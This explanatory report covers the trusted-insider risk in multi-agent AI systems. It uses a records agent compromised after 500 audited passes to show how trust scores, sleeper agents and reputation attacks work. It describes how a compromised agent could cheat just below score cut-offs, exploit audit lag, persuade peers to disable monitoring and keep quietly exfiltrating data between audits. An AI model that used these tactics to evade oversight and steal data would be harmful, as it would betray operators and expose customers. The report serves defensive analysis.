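# The trusted insider problem in multi-agent systems: when an agent with a good record is compromised

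## Trusted insiders, track records and AI agents

The trusted insider problem in multi-agent systems is the risk that an AI agent with a long record of good work starts serving someone else's goals while keeping the access and trust it has earned. Security specialists have long studied the same problem in human employees. It became a concern for AI mostly in 2025 and 2026, as companies began letting agents exchange messages, divide up work and check one another.

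Suppose a company runs six agents. One of them, the records agent, has passed all 500 of its audited tasks. It reads the customer database, can send email outside the company, and checks the other five agents' work. Just after task 500, an attacker gains control of it. Nothing in the company's files changes at that moment. The record still shows 500 passes, the database credentials still work, and the other five agents keep submitting their work to it.

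In this report, an agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues tasks by taking actions such as reading files, sending messages or calling tools. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a language model, which can write a travel plan, with an agent, which can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. A multi-agent system is several agents that exchange messages and divide work among themselves. Kong and colleagues say such systems are needed because developers increasingly build agents for one kind of job, so a whole task takes several of them.

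An audit checks one action against a standard. The result goes into the agent's track record, the stored history of verdicts on its past actions. An agent is compromised if a change, whatever its cause, leads it to serve ends its operator did not authorise. An attack is the obvious cause, but Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, also describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers modify an agent's instructions over time until its behaviour goes wrong. The definition leaves out intent because Martin and Mercer doubt that language models deceive in the way people do, and because the company in the example loses the same customer data whether or not the records agent can have intentions.

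An agent's track record belongs to a name, and what runs under that name can change, which has no close parallel in people. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for identifying agents across organisations, notes that an agent's behaviour depends on both its model and its prompt (the standing instructions it works under), and so requires that both be open to checking while the agent runs. It lists replacement of the model and tampering with the prompt among the threats. If someone swaps the model behind the records agent at task 501, the company has, in a fairly literal sense, a new agent with a track record that the old one earned.

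### What "trust" covers

Saying that the company trusts the records agent could mean that its staff believe the agent is reliable, that they have given it access to the database and to outside email, or that the other five agents give its word a lot of weight when they form their own answers. People switch between these meanings without noticing. Martin and Mercer define trust as a psychological state, a readiness to accept vulnerability because one expects good behaviour from another. But they also write that an organisation trusts someone by giving them access to things it values, which means changing their permissions.

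An agent's access can change independently of how much people trust it. Human employees tend to gain access over time, partly because nobody cancels their old rights when they change roles. Security people call this privilege creep. Martin and Mercer expect it in AI systems too, and add that an agent might persuade a manager that it cannot do its job without more access. Perhaps nobody at the company decided that one agent should both read the customer database and write to outsiders, and the email permission is left over from a project that ended in the spring. The 500 passes are a reason to expect good work on task 501, but they have no bearing on whether the agent needs outside email to do it.

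Weight among peers is the easiest sense of trust to overlook, because no administrator grants it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents often treat each other's messages as trusted analysis, plans or approvals. A compromised agent can therefore persuade a more privileged one to perform a sensitive operation, such as disabling monitoring, because the request arrives as ordinary language and does not pass through a strict permission check. An agent that its peers trust can thus bring about actions it has no permission to take itself. For example, if the records agent cannot issue refunds but one of the other five agents can, that agent may issue a refund because the records agent tells it to.

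Some designs deliberately use one number for all of this. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent a trust score between 0 and 1, computed from past audits. The score estimates the agent's reliability, but it also helps decide which agents may sit on the "jury" that examines suspicious instructions and how heavily each juror's vote counts. An agent whose score drops below about 0.3 loses its connections to the rest of the system. A new agent starts with the maximum score of 1.0. A single number leaves only one thing to keep up to date, but overestimating an agent's reliability then directly gives it more influence and keeps it in the system.

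### Takeovers and sleepers

The records agent did what its operator wanted for 500 tasks, and then something changed. A sleeper, by contrast, is hostile from the start but behaves well until a chosen moment or trigger. Li and colleagues built their defence for sleepers. In their experiments, they picked certain code-writing agents as adversaries in advance and had them work normally until particular triggers set off the hostile behaviour. If the records agent had been a sleeper, the company's file on it would be exactly the same, with 500 audits and 500 passes.

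The two cases differ in whether there was anything to find on the first day. *The Enemy Within?* (BaMaung, McIlhatton and colleagues, 2016) draws the same distinction among human insiders, between the recruit who joins an organisation in order to exploit it and the existing employee whom an outsider "turns", by money or under duress. Document checks, references and background checks are aimed at the recruit. For threats from existing staff, BaMaung and colleagues suggest other measures, such as a safe channel for colleagues to report suspicions.

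Martin and Mercer apply this to AI by distinguishing pre-trust from in-trust measures. Before granting access, a company can read the model card (a document giving a model's purpose and test results), run evaluations of honesty, and ask where the model came from and what data went into it. After granting access, it can only monitor the agent. The records agent would rightly have passed all the entry checks. Such checks can usefully measure how easily an agent is manipulated, but they cannot detect a takeover that has not happened yet.

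A sleeper is already compromised when it enters the system, so entry screening could detect it, though it may well miss it. Martin and Mercer include a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to act in covertly malicious ways and found that later safety training neither exposed nor removed the behaviour. Restoring the records agent from a copy saved at task 400 may undo a takeover, but a sleeper needs a different repair because every saved copy of it is also compromised.

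Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is rarer. The UK National Protective Security Authority's infographic *Understanding insider threats* (2015) likewise draws attention to staff who joined without malicious intent and whose loyalties changed later. Insiders also usually turn without an outsider's prompting. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, or 14.0%.

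These proportions probably do not carry over to agents. An agent has no debts and no grudge against its manager, so when a sound one starts to misbehave, outside interference or careless maintenance is a more likely explanation than it would be for a person. That suggests a larger share of takeovers from outside. Infiltration may also be more common among agents. Among people it is rare partly because it is risky for the infiltrator, who, as BaMaung and colleagues point out, has to get through recruitment. Someone who tampers with a model before its release runs that risk once, and customers then install the copies themselves. Nobody has the counts to settle this. Martin and Mercer knew of few cases of AI insiders in 2025, which they found unsurprising because no one was actively searching for them.

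### Two older fields

Much of the systematic research on human insiders comes from the CERT programme, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The work began in 2001 in partnership with the US Secret Service, according to the institute's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020). The partners collected real incidents and looked for patterns. A 2004 Secret Service release reported that insiders carried out 83% of the incidents physically from within their own organisation, during normal business hours. Defences built to keep strangers out do little against an employee who is already inside.

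The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Insider Threats* (2005) that the researchers were looking only at attacks somebody had noticed, and that disrupting a network is far more noticeable than theft. The field has never fully fixed this weakness. The results also depend heavily on which cases are included. The study Schneier was discussing covered people who used computers to get back at their employers, and a negative event at work triggered most of the insiders' actions in 62% of cases. Among the more than a thousand malicious insiders in Carnegie Mellon's 2017 figures, only 4.6% showed signs of being disgruntled. Resentment is still one of the main warning signs that personnel security looks for in people, and an agent offers nothing equivalent to watch.

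The definition of an insider has widened over the years. The study's definition, as given in slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2006), covered only people who intentionally exceeded or misused their access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), now includes unintentional harm. Practitioners commonly sort incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, as Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust does in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). A malicious insider intends harm, while a negligent one causes it through carelessness, such as sending a sensitive file to the wrong address. A compromised insider's account or credentials have been taken over by an outsider, often without the insider knowing. The records agent belongs in the compromised group. It would hardly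 have counted as an insider under the 2006 definition, since somebody would first have had to show that it acted intentionally.

The other field behind the problem is reputation research, which began with the question of how strangers can trust one another. A buyer on an online market such as eBay cannot vet the seller, so the two rate each other after each sale, and the next buyer looks at the seller's total. Peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers share files directly, had the same problem and no company to manage it. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003, pools the ratings that peers give one another and gives more weight to those from well-rated peers. Such research produced the trust score, a number computed from a track record and used to decide how far to rely on someone. In the settings it studied, a high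 score mostly did not give its holder privileged access. A highly rated seller could cheat a buyer but could not use the rating to get into the market's customer database.

Insider research, by contrast, focused more on access than on track records. Its subjects held keys and passwords and knew the building, but their employers seldom had anything like a complete, scored history of their actions. The records agent has a score, as a seller does, and credentials, as an employee does. In many systems, the score helps determine which credentials the agent gets.

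Language-model agents made this combination common within about two years. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to reach outside data and tools. In April 2025 Google proposed the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which lets agents from different makers work together. By the time of Kong and colleagues' 2025 survey, hundreds of companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had announced that they were adopting Anthropic's protocol. Specialists in insider risk were slower to take up AI. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary by Martin and Mercer for RUSI, a London security think tank, observed that most security practitioners were not thinking about AI, nor most AI experts about insider risk.

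By 2026 the two vocabularies had begun to mix. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues in a section on insider threats that agents create insider risk through autonomy rather than human intent, because a compromised agent can act under valid credentials for a long time and its actions look legitimate. Li and colleagues compare sleeper agents to an insider attack and propose audit-based trust scores as a defense, citing EigenTrust, so their design draws on both fields. ATI, from November, treats each agent as an independent principal, a party with its own identity that can be held accountable for its actions, and lists compromised agents and malicious insiders as separate threats.

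Official guidance has changed less. CISA revised its 2020 guide for insider threat programmes on September 9, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The new material on AI, as SecureWorld describes it, covers people who use AI to manipulate or deceive employees. It does not treat an AI agent as a possible insider, although Rex Booth, security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that insiders now include agents operating within the enterprise.

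## What a good record proves and how it can be misused

A long run of passes gives the company two reasons to rely on its records agent. The passes are evidence of what the agent is like, because a careless agent would probably have failed some audits by now. An agent that expects to gain from future work also has a motive to keep its record clean. In *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, Cabral (2005) calls the first mechanism "reputation", where people believe someone to be something, such as a maker of good products. He calls the second "trust", where people expect someone to do something because cheating would lose that person future business.

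In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) use films and restaurants to illustrate the difference between learning about fixed quality and giving a seller a reason to keep quality high. Nobody can change the quality of a film after its release, so reviews only help people learn what it is like. A chef who owns a restaurant keeps choosing between fresh ingredients and cheap ones, and diners count on the chef wanting them back. Most real sellers combine a fixed level of skill with a choice about effort. Research on software agents has a similar distinction between signalling and sanctioning, which Hazard and Singh use in *An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation* to measure how trust and reputation systems work.

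Neither reason holds after a takeover. The agent's 500 passes were earned under its original controller, and whoever controls it at task 501 may have no plans beyond task 502.

### What the passes are evidence of

Suppose a sound agent passes 99% of its audits and a careless one passes 90%, and the company considers both kinds equally likely at first. In Cabral's model of learning about a seller, each audit result multiplies the odds that the agent is sound by the ratio of the two kinds' rates for that result. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and a failure by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. After 50 straight passes, the odds are about 117 to 1 that the agent is sound, and after 500 the company can practically rule out carelessness.

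The calculation works because sound and careless agents pass audits at different rates. If a sleeper passes as often as a sound agent until its trigger arrives, its record doesn't help the company tell the two apart. Each pass multiplies the odds that the agent is a sleeper by exactly 1. If one agent in a hundred was a sleeper on delivery, one in a hundred is still a sleeper after 500 passes. Cabral describes a commercial version, in which an opportunistic seller works hard early on to be taken for a good one, then stops making any effort in the last period because there are no later sales to protect.

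A takeover makes the company's evidence about an agent out of date, even if that evidence was good when the company collected it. The basic calculation assumes that the agent remains the same kind of agent. Cabral also considers sellers whose type can change, with a fixed probability, from one period to the next. Buyers who have just learned for certain what a seller is like then become slightly unsure again. If the chance of a takeover between one task and the next is 1 in 1,000, the company can never be more than 99.9% confident that the original controller is running the next task. Only making takeovers rarer would raise that limit, and another 5,000 passes would not.

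The records agent probably had little incentive to protect its record even before a takeover. It earns no income, and its operator can copy or delete it. The vendor that sells the agent and the team that runs it are the ones with something to lose. They still want it to behave well after a takeover, but they no longer control what it does.

### Names that change hands

Economists have studied a similar gap between a record and the person who earned it, because businesses are often sold along with their names. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name, which summarises its reputation. The model assumes that clients cannot see when ownership changes, so there is always an active market for names, in which a newcomer can buy a reputation that somebody else built. In a later model, from *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of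 a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. By the same logic, every pass the records agent collects makes its record more attractive to someone who had no part in earning it.

Tadelis also found that no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. The intuition seems to be that if clients could be sure that only competent owners bought good names, they would pay well to hire anyone who held one, and incompetent owners would then want to buy them too. In a takeover, unlike a sale, the original operator neither agrees nor gets paid, but customers still cannot infer from a name's good reputation that its current holder deserves it.

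Filipovich (2000) examined several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers and found that trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse, even though retiring owners would seem to have a reason to stay honest if they want to sell their names for a good price. Deb (2012), in *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, showed that customers may go on trusting a reputed name even when they see it change hands, so telling them about the change of owner is not a simple fix either. That trust can be reasonable in Deb's model, because the market helps separate competent firms from the rest. Staff at a company that openly replaces the model behind its records agent are in a somewhat similar position and may go on trusting the name, but they have less reason to than Deb's customers unless somebody has tested the replacement.

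Designers of reputation systems have mostly worried about agents escaping a bad record, rather than attackers taking over an agent with a good one. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) describes agents that cheat, acquire a low reputation and then change identity to start afresh, which researchers call whitewashing. Requiring agents to prove their identity makes whitewashing harder, but it does little against a takeover if the attacker controls an agent whose credentials are genuine.

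### From audits to a score

Many trust scores start from a formula that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online commerce. Let *p* be the agent's true pass rate, which nobody knows. Before the first audit, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the agent then passes *g* audits and fails *b*, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each value of *p* proportional to *p*^*g* × (1 − *p*)^*b*. Statisticians call the resulting curve a beta distribution, and its average is the score:

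score = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2)

Every agent starts with one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer scores 0.5. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good results and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8.

The records agent, with 500 passes and no failures, scores 501/502, or 0.998. Suppose that at task 501 it sends the customer database to a stranger, and an auditor catches this and records a failure. The score falls by only 0.002, to 501/503, or 0.996, even though this is the worst thing the agent has ever done.

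DynaTrust disconnects an agent when its score falls to about 0.3, although it computes scores differently from the plain formula. Under the plain formula, the records agent would fall below 0.3 only after 1,169 recorded failures, while a newcomer with five passes, which starts at 0.857, would need 14.

The arithmetic is correct. If the agent had one unchanging pass rate, 0.996 would be a sensible estimate after a single failure in 501 tasks. But after a takeover, the formula averages the results of two different controllers. If the company knew that the takeover had happened just after task 500, it could discard the earlier results and restart the count. One failure would then give a score of 1/3, and a second would lower it to 1/4, which is below the cut-off. Without knowing when the takeover happened, the company needs 1,169 failures before the score falls below the cut-off.

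The formula also ignores the order of results. Jøsang and Ismail describe an agent that receives 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. With equal weights, it scores 0.5, the same as an agent that has never done anything or one that alternated between good and bad for all 50 tasks. Anyone reading the full list of results would see the break after the 25th. A designer can make old results fade or failures count for more, and Jøsang and Ismail include a forgetting factor for this reason.

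### Why one betrayal costs so little

A crude formula only partly explains this, because something similar happens when observers reason perfectly. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player who deals with a succession of short-lived ones. In their simplest example, recast here as a supplier and its clients, the supplier either works carefully or cuts corners, and each client decides whether to rely on it. If the client relies on the supplier, careful work gives the supplier a payoff of 2 and the client 3, while cutting corners gives the supplier 3 and the client nothing. Whatever the client does, the supplier gets 1 more by cutting corners.

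Clients never observe whether the supplier chooses to work carefully. They see only a signal, such as whether the product works, and careful work makes a good signal more likely. They also think the supplier might be a committed type that always works carefully. An ordinary supplier therefore has a reason to work carefully for a while, so that clients keep taking it for the committed type.

Cripps and colleagues proved that this cannot last. Once clients have seen a long history, one more bad signal hardly changes their beliefs. A single lapse then does the supplier almost no harm, so it lapses now and again. The lapses add up, and eventually the clients almost certainly learn that the supplier is not the committed type. The result depends on clients seeing only noisy signals. If they could observe every action, one lapse would expose the supplier immediately, and fear of exposure could sustain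 a reputation permanently.

Audits are noisy too. A sound agent that passes 99% of its audits has less than a 1% chance of getting through 500 of them without a failure, so a company that expelled agents at their first failure would lose nearly all its sound ones. Cabral similarly notes that no seller would survive if buyers left for good whenever a product broke down, since even good products sometimes break. But tolerating occasional failures also protects a compromised agent that betrays the company only once.

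The theorem is somewhat reassuring because it implies that persistent cheating eventually shows. But it doesn't limit how long that takes, and an attacker who wants one copy of the customer database doesn't need to cheat for long. The theorem also assumes that a supplier's type never changes. For long-lasting reputations, Cripps and colleagues recommend models in which something keeps renewing the uncertainty about types. For agents, the possibility of takeover does this. A company that took this possibility seriously would never be as sure of an agent as a score of 0.998 suggests.

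### Patterns of misuse

Cheats can exploit a record in several ways, and most of the standard patterns come from research on online markets. In an on-off attack, an agent mixes good and bad conduct to keep its score from falling far enough to cause trouble. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Buhnova, 2022) also lists the opportunistic service attack, a more reactive form in which the agent provides excellent service when its reputation has dropped too low.

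The equal-weight score allows this. Over time it approaches the share of tasks on which the agent behaves well. With a cut-off of 0.3, the records agent could betray the company on two of every three tasks indefinitely and stay connected. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would still let it betray the company on one task in ten, which is far too many if each betrayal leaks a customer's file.

Even purpose-built trust models struggle with agents whose behaviour changes. In *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems that is Resilient*, Lygizou and Kalles (2025) still listed detecting such changes as an unresolved problem in the field. In their earlier simulations, frequent shifts in how well providers performed did more damage to both models they compared than any other change they tried. In their improved version, each provider reassesses itself after a job and classifies itself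 as bad if its performance has dropped too far. This worked well in simulation, but they assumed that agents were honest and willing. Someone who had taken over the records agent would have it keep classifying itself as good.

Value imbalance means being honest in small matters and cheating in large ones. Jøsang and Ismail describe a case, reported in 2001, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail conclude that a reputation is an asset its holder can cash in through a single high-value fraud.

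If a scoring system counts every transaction the same, an agent can build its reputation on small sales, cheat on a large one, and still have a good score. Gaur, Sharma and Bedi (2013), in *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce*, give the example of a seller that honestly completes five sales worth 700 each and then cheats on one worth 2,000. Without weighting by value, the seller gains as much reputation from each honest sale as it loses from the fraud, so its reputation rises overall. To address this, Gaur and Sharma (2011), in *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market*, had already proposed making the change in reputation depend on the size of the transaction.

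How well the remedy works depends on the weights. In a worked table by Gaur and colleagues, a seller with a reputation of 0.45 gains or loses 0.236 on a transaction worth 100 and 0.416 on one worth 2,500. The stakes are 25 times larger, but the change in reputation is less than twice as large. Two or three small honest sales could roughly offset the reputation lost through one large fraud. Weighting is harder for AI agents because their tasks seldom come with a price. Looking up one customer's address and exporting the entire customer table may each be recorded as a single task.

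Reputation lag is the delay between a betrayal and its effect on the score. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, explain it with a market in which buyers pay before the seller ships. A dishonest seller knows when the buyer pays that nothing will arrive, but the buyer finds out only days later. In the meantime, the seller can cheat almost any number of other buyers. If the records agent completes 200 tasks a day and its auditors report one day late, it could commit 200 betrayals while its score is still 0.998.

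The last pattern is exit, where the cheat takes advantage of a good name and then leaves. A seller who plans to close shop no longer needs that good name and can cheat as much as possible. Kerr and Cohen call this extremely difficult to combat and say that it affects most trust systems. Exit suits a takeover particularly well because the attacker loses only access to somebody else's agent, while a seller gives up a business.

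### Cheating in a simulated market

Kerr and Cohen tested some of these patterns by simulating a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a deliberate strategy. Buyers learned after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them, and they always told one another the truth. In the lag attack, a seller behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then abandoned its accounts and opened new ones. In the value-imbalance attack, the seller tried to keep a minimum ratio of honest sales to dishonest ones while saving its cheating for expensive goods.

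The simulation covered five trust systems. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers learn only from their own purchases. The beta system pools everyone's reports. TRAVOS uses similar mathematics, but its buyers consult others only when their own experience is too limited to rely on. Buyers in Yu and Singh's system also seek outside opinions when needed, through chains of referrals, and the system tracks how much a buyer does not know. Basic Trunits requires sellers to stake units of trust on every sale, with larger stakes for more valuable goods.

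The table gives a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, in the second half of each 1,000-day run. Anything above 100% means cheating paid better than honesty.

| Trust system | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tran and Cohen | 121.9% | 138.7% | 146.3% |
| Beta | 62.9% | 59.2% | 126.2% |
| TRAVOS | 57.6% | 73.8% | 225.1% |
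| Yu and Singh | 82.4% | 269.7% | 199.9% |
| Basic Trunits | 0.0% | 101.2% | 35.3% |

The beta system appears to cope well with the lag attack, but Kerr and Cohen's explanation makes this result much less reassuring for a company worried about takeovers. The cheats succeeded in their first round. They did worse when they came back under new names, because buyers had already identified reliable sellers and preferred them to unknown ones. A takeover is like the first round, because the compromised agent is already one of the preferred sellers.

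TRAVOS did badly against value imbalance because its buyers stopped using others' reports once they had enough experience with a seller, so warnings did not reach them. This probably matters among cooperating agents too. An agent that had worked with the records agent for 500 tasks, and similarly relied on its own experience, would be the last to learn that something had changed.

Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because a seller had to risk more trust on a larger sale. But it has a weakness that Kerr and Cohen call surplus trust. A seller with steady business keeps earning more units than it needs and can use the extra ones to cheat without consequence. The records agent has a large surplus of this kind under the equal-weight score, since it could fail 1,168 audits without dropping below 0.3.

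These percentages come from one example run per system, although Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs. They chose the timing of the attacks arbitrarily, so they treat a successful attack as proof of a weakness but do not conclude that a system is safe because an attack failed. They did not test exit on its own. The profits come from a market where anyone can open new accounts, so they do not show how much an attacker could gain inside a company.

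### When betrayal pays

Whether a controller gains by betraying depends on how much the controller values future income. Suppose honest work earns 10 per period and the discount factor is 0.95, meaning that income one period from now is worth 95% as much as the same income today. Honest income from the next period onwards is then worth 10 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 10 × 0.95/0.05 = 190.

If a betrayal ends the relationship for good, the controller stays honest as long as

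*v* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *G*

where *v* is the honest income per period, *δ* is the discount factor and *G* is what the betrayal brings in beyond that period's ordinary income. Cabral derives the same condition for a seller who charges 1 for a product and could save the cost of making it work. A one-off gain above 190 therefore tempts even the original owner, with no takeover at all. If none of the first 500 tasks offered a gain of more than 50, the 500 passes are weak evidence about how the owner would handle a task that offered 400.

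Cabral considers a borrower whose honest returns vary from period to period and who can always run off with the loan. Lenders have to worry about the periods when honesty pays least, even if it pays well enough on average. With the records agent, the temptation is more likely to vary than the honest returns. Each new permission can raise the largest possible gain from a betrayal, while the income from honest work may stay the same. An owner who had every reason to behave when the agent could only read addresses may have less reason once it can export the database.

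Suppose an attacker has taken over the agent and expects a 50% chance of losing control before each new period. The effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, and the value of future honest work falls from 190 to about 9. Even that figure assumes that the attacker collects the 10 per period. Usually the operator gets that benefit, so future honest work is worth nothing to the attacker, and any gain from betrayal outweighs it.

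Some attackers are more patient. Suppose one can quietly take information worth 30 per period and expects to keep control for a long time. With the same discount factor of 0.95, that future is worth 570, so the attacker will want to protect the agent's record as carefully as its owner did. The audited tasks will continue to go well. Good results after task 500 therefore don't rule out a takeover, especially if auditors check only the agent's assigned work.

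Making trust harder to earn does not solve the problem either. Cabral shows that buyers can deter sellers from cheating and returning under a new name if every newcomer must first invest enough money in its name or start with small transactions. Companies do something similar when they give a new agent minor tasks and narrow access for its first few months. This discourages an outsider from repeatedly introducing new agents, because each one has to go through the same probation. But an attacker who takes over the records agent can skip the wait, because its operator has already put it through probation.

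## When a trusted insider does more harm than an outsider

An attacker who takes over the records agent skips its probation, along with much of the other work that an outsider has to do. But that alone does not make the agent the company's biggest risk. Expected harm depends on how likely a compromise is as well as how bad it would be, and an agent with a long record may be harder to compromise than a new one. A rough formula is:

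expected harm = *p* × min(*r* × *t*, *V*)

Here *p* is the chance of a compromise over some period, *r* is the damage the compromised agent does per day, *t* is the number of days before someone stops it, and *V* is the value of everything the agent can reach.

Suppose the database holds 100,000 customers' records and the compromised agent copies 2,000 a day. If the company stops it after 10 days, 20,000 records have leaked. After 50 days they all have, and further delay does no more damage. A new agent that can read only 1,000 records can leak only those 1,000, however long it runs. If the compromised agent can export the whole table in an afternoon, even fairly quick detection comes too late.

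### The steps a takeover skips

An outsider who wants the database has to get into the company's systems, gain permission to read customer records, find those records, and copy them without being noticed. Someone who takes over the records agent still has to get in, while a sleeper doesn't, because the company installs it. In both cases, the remaining steps are much easier. The agent already has the credentials, and its instructions and stored work describe the systems it uses. It reads customer records and emails people outside the company every day, so a theft can look like ordinary work.

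If each of the four steps had a 50% chance of success and any failure ended the attack, an outsider would succeed about 6% of the time. An attacker who needed only the first step would succeed 50% of the time. These odds are invented, and real steps are not independent, but the example shows why removing a few obstacles can matter so much.

Human insiders mostly use the access they already have. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), produced for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, examined 80 frauds, mostly in US banking and finance. Insiders committed 67 of them and outsiders 13. In 52 of the 80 cases, the culprit used access that the organisation had authorised, at the time or earlier. In another five, the culprit got around procedures by non-technical means, such as altering bank statements and hand-delivering them to customers. Only six of the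 80 cases involved people in technical jobs.

A trusted insider's advantage in avoiding notice is less clear, because outsiders often go unnoticed too. Verizon's *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which drew on more than 500 investigations by its forensic team, found that victims had failed to discover 75% of the breaches themselves. The investigators rated 83% of the attacks as not highly difficult. Taking over a trusted agent therefore helps an attacker most at a company that is otherwise well defended. If anyone who gets in can already access the customer database, the records agent's credentials add little.

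### Losses by length of service and rank

The best-known figures on trust and losses come from *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for, each the largest that an investigator had handled between January 2024 and September 2025. Losses rose steadily with the culprit's length of service.

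| Length of service | Share of cases | Lower quartile of loss | Median loss | Upper quartile of loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 1 year | 10% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $240,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $494,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $30,000 | $138,000 | $984,000 |
| Over 10 years | 21% | $32,000 | $200,000 | $1,100,000 |

The typical fraud by someone with over ten years' service cost four times as much as one by someone in their first year. The groups overlap a lot, though. A quarter of the first-year frauds cost $240,000 or more, which is above the median for the longest-serving group.

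Rank made a bigger difference. The median loss was $50,000 for ordinary employees, $125,000 for managers and $475,000 for owners and executives. Frauds by owners and executives also lasted longer, with a median of 23 months against 8 for employees. Their frauds lasted about 2.9 times as long but caused 9.5 times the loss, so time alone does not explain the gap. These ratios suggest that senior people also took roughly three times as much per month, although dividing medians gives only a rough estimate.

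None of this proves that trust causes larger losses. People with long service tend to be older and more senior, and ACFE does not separate these effects. Its sample also leaves out smaller cases by design, because each investigator reported only their largest. The figures also don't show how likely a long-serving employee is to commit fraud, since ACFE does not report how many honest employees fall into each group. The culprits' clean histories are hard to interpret for the same reason. About 88% had never faced a fraud charge and 85% had no known history of punishment by an employer for fraud, but most honest employees presumably have clean histories too.

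Cummings and colleagues found that, in the 47 insider cases with known dates, insiders began the fraud more than five years after being hired, on average. Their organisations then took an average of almost 32 months to detect it. Managers caused a median loss of $200,106, compared with $112,188 for other staff, and their frauds lasted an average of 33 months, compared with 18.

Longer frauds cost more in total, but not in proportion to their length. Cases lasting at least 32 months cost about $479,000 on average, compared with about $383,000 for shorter ones. The long-running thieves took less each month, which may have helped them escape attention. In the formula, *r* and *t* partly offset each other, because an insider who steals slowly can go undetected for longer.

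Frauds that used personal information, such as customers' account details, are the most like the theft of a customer database, and they fit the pattern less neatly. Their median loss was $52,339, compared with $186,000 in other cases, and the insiders had spent less time at the organisation, 7.5 years on average against 11.2. The loss figures count only what the victim organisation lost, so they may understate the harm to customers. Even so, access appears to matter more than seniority for this kind of theft. In one case, call-centre staff who could see customer records passed copies to an outsider, and the organisation lost more than $2.2 million.

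These 80 cases are a selective sample. Nearly all the insider cases ended in a conviction, and organisations often don't prosecute small losses or cases that might embarrass them. Because they had only 13 outsider cases, Cummings and colleagues call their comparison between insiders and outsiders informal. The evidence on tenure and rank is therefore mostly about which insiders do more damage than other insiders.

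### How trust weakens the checks

In one case, good work created an opportunity for fraud. An accountant performed so well that her employer gave her sole responsibility for two clients' accounts. One was a staffing agency that her supervisor owned. The accountant added a fake employee to the agency's payroll and paid herself through it for six years, taking more than $100,000. The supervisor noticed that money was missing only when she was preparing to buy a house.

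Cummings and colleagues describe a loop they call the "Insider Trust Trap". An organisation that trusts a manager relaxes the controls that would detect fraud. It then sees fewer signs of fraud, which makes it trust the manager more. Excessive trust can also lead the organisation to give the manager more privileges and remove controls that prevent fraud, and can make subordinates unwilling to report broken rules. The loop fits many of the cases, but Cummings and colleagues present their model as hypotheses for later research to test.

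Something similar may be happening with AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, users have to approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

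But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is a reasonable reading, so the figures aren't simply evidence that people lose interest in oversight.

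If an agent is taken over, requiring approval gives a person a chance to stop a harmful action before it happens, while an interruption usually depends on someone noticing a problem. The most common reason people interrupted Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that did its assigned work well while quietly copying a file would give its user neither reason to interrupt.

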